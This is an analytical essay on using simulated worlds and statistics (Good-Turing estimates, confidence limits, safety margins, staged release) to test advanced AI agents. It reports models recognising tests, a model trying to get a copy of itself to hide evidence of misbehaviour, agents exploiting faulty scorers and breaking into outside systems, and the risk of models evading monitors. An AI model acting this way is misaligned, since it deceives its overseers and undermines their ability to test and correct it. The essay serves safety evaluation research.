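Some language models notice that they are in a test. In one episode from Dharna and colleagues' collection, Anthropic's researchers hid a sentence about pizza toppings in a large set of documents about programming and start-ups, then asked Claude 3 Opus a question that only this sentence answered. The model found the sentence and added that somebody might have put it there as a joke or to check whether the model was paying attention. The remark did not change the model's answer, so the episode is evidence only that a model can recognise a test, not that it will behave differently in one.

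METR has more worrying evidence. It observed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

Cannell wants to prevent this by keeping agents ignorant, in worlds without even a word for simulation. That should stop an agent from working out by reasoning that it is in a test. But Ofria's organisms passed his test without reasoning at all, because the test differed consistently from their ordinary environment and he kept whichever organisms passed.

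A simbox could have the same weakness. The agents never see the judges' ratings, but the designers use them to decide which architectures to develop further. If the moral dilemmas that designers arrange are always a little more dramatic than the rest of village life, then over many rounds the designers might select architectures whose agents behave well in dramatic situations. Judges could guard against this by also rating randomly chosen moments from an agent's whole life.

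Random checks need to be frequent if misbehaviour is rare. If an agent behaves badly in a fraction p of situations, chosen at random, the chance that k independent checks all miss it is

(1 − p)^k.

If each independent check has a 50% chance of catching a problem, ten checks will all miss it about 0.1% of the time. If that chance is 1%, ten checks will all miss it about 90% of the time, and 200 checks will all miss it about 13% of the time.

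Agents can also exploit a test without disguising anything, as the NetHack players did and as some research agents did when they took advantage of faulty scoring programs. A better simulation would not have stopped the NetHack players, because the fault was in the program that judged success. The consequences can also extend beyond the score. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents under evaluation had broken into the systems of outside organisations.

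METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, which was fairly open. METR thinks this suggests that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. This argument has some force, but catching open cheating does not show that OpenAI could catch misbehaviour that a model carefully hides. METR itself says that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection.

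### When values fail at higher capability

An agent's values can stay the same while its behaviour changes. For example, a simulated villager might want other people to say that they are happy. While he has only ordinary abilities, the best way to achieve this is to help them, so he repairs roofs and shares his harvest, and the judges give him high marks for altruism. Then he invents a drug that makes people say they are happy whatever happens to them, and puts it in the well.

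The judges thought he might have cared about his neighbours' welfare or only about what they said. He would have acted the same way in either case until he had the drug, so the judges could not have learned which was true by watching him repair roofs. The NetHack scoring program had a similar fault. It rewarded agents for standing next to something that looked like the Oracle, which was harmless until agents became good enough at exploring to find a way to do this without travelling to the Oracle.

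Cannell's final test, in which the winning agent gains power over its whole world, is a good way to expose such values, because an agent with absolute power may no longer need to help anyone. But the test doesn't make the agent more intelligent. If a harmful plan requires more intelligence than the agent has, the agent will not think of it, however much power the designers give it.

The apparent size of the world could also matter. An agent that grows up in a poor village might seem unambitious because there is so little to gain. Cannell thinks designers can avoid this by making the world larger, which would take little extra computation because most of a simulation's computation goes to the agents' minds and games already generate enormous worlds automatically. This seems right about scenery, but it is less clear that an agent would develop great ambitions in a vast but mostly empty world.

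### The same code outside the sandbox

Before Cannell published his full scheme, a critic raised an objection that does not depend on deception or self-improvement. An AGI might start as fairly simple code that learns its abilities and goals. This code could grow into an agent that behaves well when designers run it in a sandbox, but into one that behaves dangerously when they run it again with access to the real world, because it learns from different experiences.

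Cannell agreed that simulation alone could not make an AGI safe. He compared it to ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that let researchers measure how well a system recognised objects. Somebody still had to design a good system, and a simbox likewise can only show whether a design works.

He answered the objection by saying that designers should test the code in a wide enough range of worlds to cover the situations it might encounter after release. He thought this would be easier than simulating a nuclear explosion, where the physics has to be exactly right, because intelligence and altruism work in much the same way in universes with very different physics. The worlds would not need to contain humans, he thought, because agents would learn to serve the values of many kinds of other agents and would do the same for us on release. He thought this would be about as safe as bringing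 new people into the world.

The critic doubted that principles such as "recognise other agents and empower them" were as simple and universal as Cannell supposed. Even a simple animatronic robot can seem to have a mind. An AGI that devoted itself to empowering such robots would be making a serious mistake, and testing it in a simulated world without them would never have revealed that tendency.

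Designers could test part of Cannell's answer by developing architectures in some kinds of world, judging them in quite different ones, and checking whether the designs that were most altruistic in the first group of worlds were also the most altruistic in the second. If the ranking changed a lot, designers would have little reason to trust the ranking in our world.

However, such a test could not cover self-improvement. Cannell intends his worlds to have a physics in which minds are separate from matter and computers are impossible, so an agent in any of them can never examine or change the network that runs it, as it could in our world. Building more simulated worlds would not fix this, because they would all differ from ours in the respect that matters most for new machine learning techniques.

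### What repeated runs can establish

Suppose that designers run a simulation 200 times and record every technique that the agents discover. Many techniques turn up again and again, but nine of them each appear in only one run. The Good-Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses these one-off discoveries to estimate the chance of something new in the next run:

f₁ / n = 9 / 200 = 4.5%,

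where f₁ is the number of techniques that appeared exactly once and n is the number of runs.

This works because the next run is in much the same position relative to the earlier runs as each of the 200 runs is to the other 199. If the nine one-off techniques came from nine different runs, then nine of the 200 runs produced a technique that no other run did. The next run's chance of producing something new should therefore be about 9/200, or 0.045. If a single run can produce several new techniques, 0.045 is the expected number of them, and the chance of at least one is no higher than that.

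Designers may also worry about one particular technique that has never appeared. The formula that Ning and colleagues use when fresh agents fail to recover a result also gives an upper limit, p, on the technique's chance of appearing in each run. With 200 runs and a 5% risk of setting the limit too low,

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 1.5%.

If a technique has not appeared in about 200 runs, its chance of appearing in each run could still be as high as 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The designers would need about 3,000 runs without the technique to lower that limit to 0.1%.

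Even a small chance of discovering a technique matters, because an agent may have many more runs after release than during the test. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of discovering a technique in each run, there is an 82% chance that it won't discover it in 200 test runs. If the developer then deploys 1,000 copies for one run each, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will.

Software testers have already tried estimates of this kind. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied them to fuzzers, programs that feed other software huge numbers of semi-random inputs to find security flaws. He borrows from ecology, treating each input as an insect collected in a rainforest and each path the software takes in response as a species. After 12 hours on a program that reads images, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next input would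 reveal a new path was therefore about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, it had fallen to 0.8 in a million.

The rare discoveries can also indicate how many paths remain. With f₂ for the number that have occurred exactly twice, Böhme estimates the number still undiscovered as

((n − 1) / n) · f₁² / (2f₂).

If five techniques had each appeared exactly twice in the 200 simulation runs, the estimate would be about eight undiscovered techniques. Böhme's fuzzer ran for a week and found 5,392 of an estimated 5,408 paths without causing a crash.

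*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that when no error has appeared, the Good-Turing estimate gives an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes one. The limit holds because an error would be a new kind of behaviour, and the estimate covers all new kinds. Likewise, if none of the agents' techniques so far has been dangerous, the estimated chance that the next run produces a new and dangerous one is at most 4.5%.

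The designers can only count techniques they recognise, so they could miss a learning procedure that exists only in an agent's weights. The result also depends on what they count as the same technique. If all nine one-off discoveries were optimizers, and other runs had also produced optimizers, then no new family of techniques appeared just once. The estimated chance of a new technique would still be 4.5%, but that of a new family would be zero. Zero is too optimistic, since any one new family could have a chance of up to 1.5%, but the example shows why designers can expect to forecast families more reliably than individual techniques.

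### Why self-improvement breaks the estimates

Both calculations assume that the runs are independent. If the 200 runs consisted of 20 groups of ten, and the runs in each group always produced the same techniques because they shared so much, the designers would have only 20 independent observations. The limit for a technique they had never seen would rise from 1.5% to 14%.

The calculations also assume that the agent stays the same. Böhme says that his estimates apply only to inputs that the fuzzer being used can generate, and a different fuzzer might reach paths that the first never could. An agent that has improved itself is like a different fuzzer, and may easily discover techniques that were beyond the agent in the test.

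Even an ordinary fuzzer adapts to some extent, because it builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached new parts of the program. Ten minutes into one run, Böhme's fuzzer had executed 70.5% of the program's statements. His formula predicted 71.7% after 15 minutes, but the actual figure was 83.3%. He attributes the jump to the fuzzer's adaptive choice of inputs. Most later predictions were within one percentage point. This may give designers only limited encouragement, because a fuzzer eventually runs out of new paths in a fixed program, and nobody knows whether an agent that improves itself is close to running out of techniques.

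A chain of discoveries shows how weak the evidence can become. Suppose that agents can find technique B only after they have found technique A, and that A appears in 4 of the 200 runs. None of those four agents finds B. The designers might report that B failed to appear in 200 runs and put its chance at no more than 1.5%. But 196 of those runs could not have produced B. For an agent that already has A, the limit is

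1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 53%.

If the released agent has found A or been given it, B could be more likely than not. In replay experiments with digital organisms, what the organisms acquired later also depended on what they had acquired earlier. Designers could get better evidence by starting a new set of 200 runs with agents that already have A. They would have to repeat this for B and for every later technique that others might depend on.

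### Which uses need which foresight

Designers use simulations for several purposes, and some of them require much less foresight than others.

| Use of the simulation | What the designers must foresee | Effect of an unforeseen discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing designs | Nothing, for a ranking at the tested capability; roughly how much each design will gain, for a later ranking | The ranking may change if one design gains more than another |
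| Finding failures | Nothing | The failures already found remain real, but new ones may appear |
| Certifying safety at the tested capability | Effect: whether capability will stay within the tested range | The certificate lapses when capability leaves that range |
| Certifying safety after self-improvement | Usually the method, or a guarantee that holds whatever the method is | The certificate may be worthless |

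Finding failures is the safest use of a simulated test. If an agent with power over its world enslaves everyone in it, the designers have learned something important about that design, and no later invention will make it untrue. They still need to check whether a flaw in the simulation caused the failure. If it did, they have at least found a flaw to repair, as OpenAI's researchers did when the hiders in their hide-and-seek simulation ran away forever.

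Comparisons between architectures are nearly as safe if designers draw only modest conclusions from them. If architecture A behaves better than architecture B in hundreds of varied worlds, that is a good reason to work on A. It is a weaker reason to believe that A would still behave better after both had improved themselves, because the architecture that learns faster may also change more.

A certificate is a stronger claim, because it is a claim that something will not happen. At the tested level of capability, repeated runs can support such a claim within the limits of the figures above. After self-improvement, the designers would be certifying an agent they have never observed. They could not learn the new agent's goals from either a forecast of effect or a forecast of kind. They would need to know the method and study it, or have an objective that provably stays safe across large gains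 in capability, which Millidge hoped researchers would look for.

### Safety margins

One response to uncertainty is to leave a margin. Engineers build a bridge to carry more than the heaviest load they expect, and designers could likewise prepare for an agent several times as capable as the one they tested. They would need only a rough forecast of how much the agent's discoveries could increase its capabilities.

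The size of the margin is hard to choose. METR's usual method put GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours. A fourfold margin would allow for about 45 hours, which covers that method's entire 95% interval but falls well short of the 71 hours METR obtained by excluding cheating attempts. Covering the highest estimate would take a margin of about 24-fold, before allowing for any discovery the model might make later. A margin also lasts for less and less time if each doubling of software efficiency comes sooner than the last.

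Evaluators can attach conditions to a margin. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it found that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose risks through automated AI research or through models copying themselves out of human control. This was in effect a margin for models that did not yet exist. METR later checked whether the finding still applied to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, in line with the trend. It also found no changes that mattered for these risks in the model's architecture, in what its training rewarded, or in the tools and access available to it.

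This is a sensible way to use a forecast of kind. METR did not need to know which improvements OpenAI would make, as long as they were of a familiar kind. If OpenAI had introduced a radically new architecture, the finding would no longer have applied, and OpenAI would have known. When an agent improves itself, nobody may know that such a change has happened. A new learning procedure in the agent's weights could violate the finding's conditions without changing the code that the evaluators inspect.

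### Retesting after each gain

Designers could also retest an agent whenever it becomes noticeably more capable. This is harder than using a margin, because they have to detect the gain, stop the agent from using its new ability in the meantime, and finish the new test before the next gain arrives. Retesting works best when improvements come in separate steps that somebody has to approve, such as a company's releases of new model versions, and worst when an agent improves a little every hour.

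Repeated testing can also let an unsafe design pass by chance. Suppose an unsafe design has a 10% chance of passing a test, and the designers adjust it slightly and try again whenever it fails. If they try 20 unsafe versions, each with an independent 10% chance, the probability that at least one passes is 88%. A pass on the 20th attempt is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than a pass on the first. The designers can reduce this problem by reserving some simulated worlds, using them once on the final candidate, and never adjusting a design in response to the result.

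METR similarly worries that developers may teach models to hide misbehaviour if they keep correcting what they detect. It praises OpenAI for not training against the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers, because that would pressure the model to conceal its intentions. METR adds that outsiders running a traditional evaluation before release can't check whether models are merely getting better at evading monitors, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems. Designers of a sealed simulation would have this access. They can save every state of an agent's network and compare the states before and after each gain, although they may not understand the differences.

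### Staged release

A developer that releases an agent in stages starts with a small group of users, monitors what happens, and widens access if nothing goes wrong. This addresses the objection that the same code may behave differently outside the sandbox, because the agent now runs on real computers and deals with real people. Staged release also provides more runs. If 3,000 monitored uses show no sign of a particular technique, the chance of it appearing in any one use is probably below 0.1%, provided that the uses are independent and the monitors would notice it.

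The earliest stage is usually inside the company. METR credits OpenAI's extensive monitoring of its internal deployments with revealing some of GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour, which is good evidence that problems can be found at this stage. METR's report is not fully independent oversight, because OpenAI had to approve it before publication, although METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.

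Staged release does not require designers to foresee any technique, but it assumes that the first failures will be small. If a technique has a 1.5% chance of appearing in each use, 3,000 uses will produce it about 45 times on average. This is a good way to learn about a technique that wastes computing power, but it is dangerous if the technique lets an agent escape from control. An agent might also recognise that it is in an early stage, or lack the computing power to benefit from a technique until the final stage.

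Ofria's eventual solution resembles the most careful form of staged release, because he kept checking organisms after they had entered the main environment. A developer could monitor deployed agents in the same way and shut down any whose abilities suddenly exceeded those of the tested version. Ofria could delete an organism as soon as it outpaced its ancestors, but a developer that has given customers copies of an agent's weights cannot take them back.
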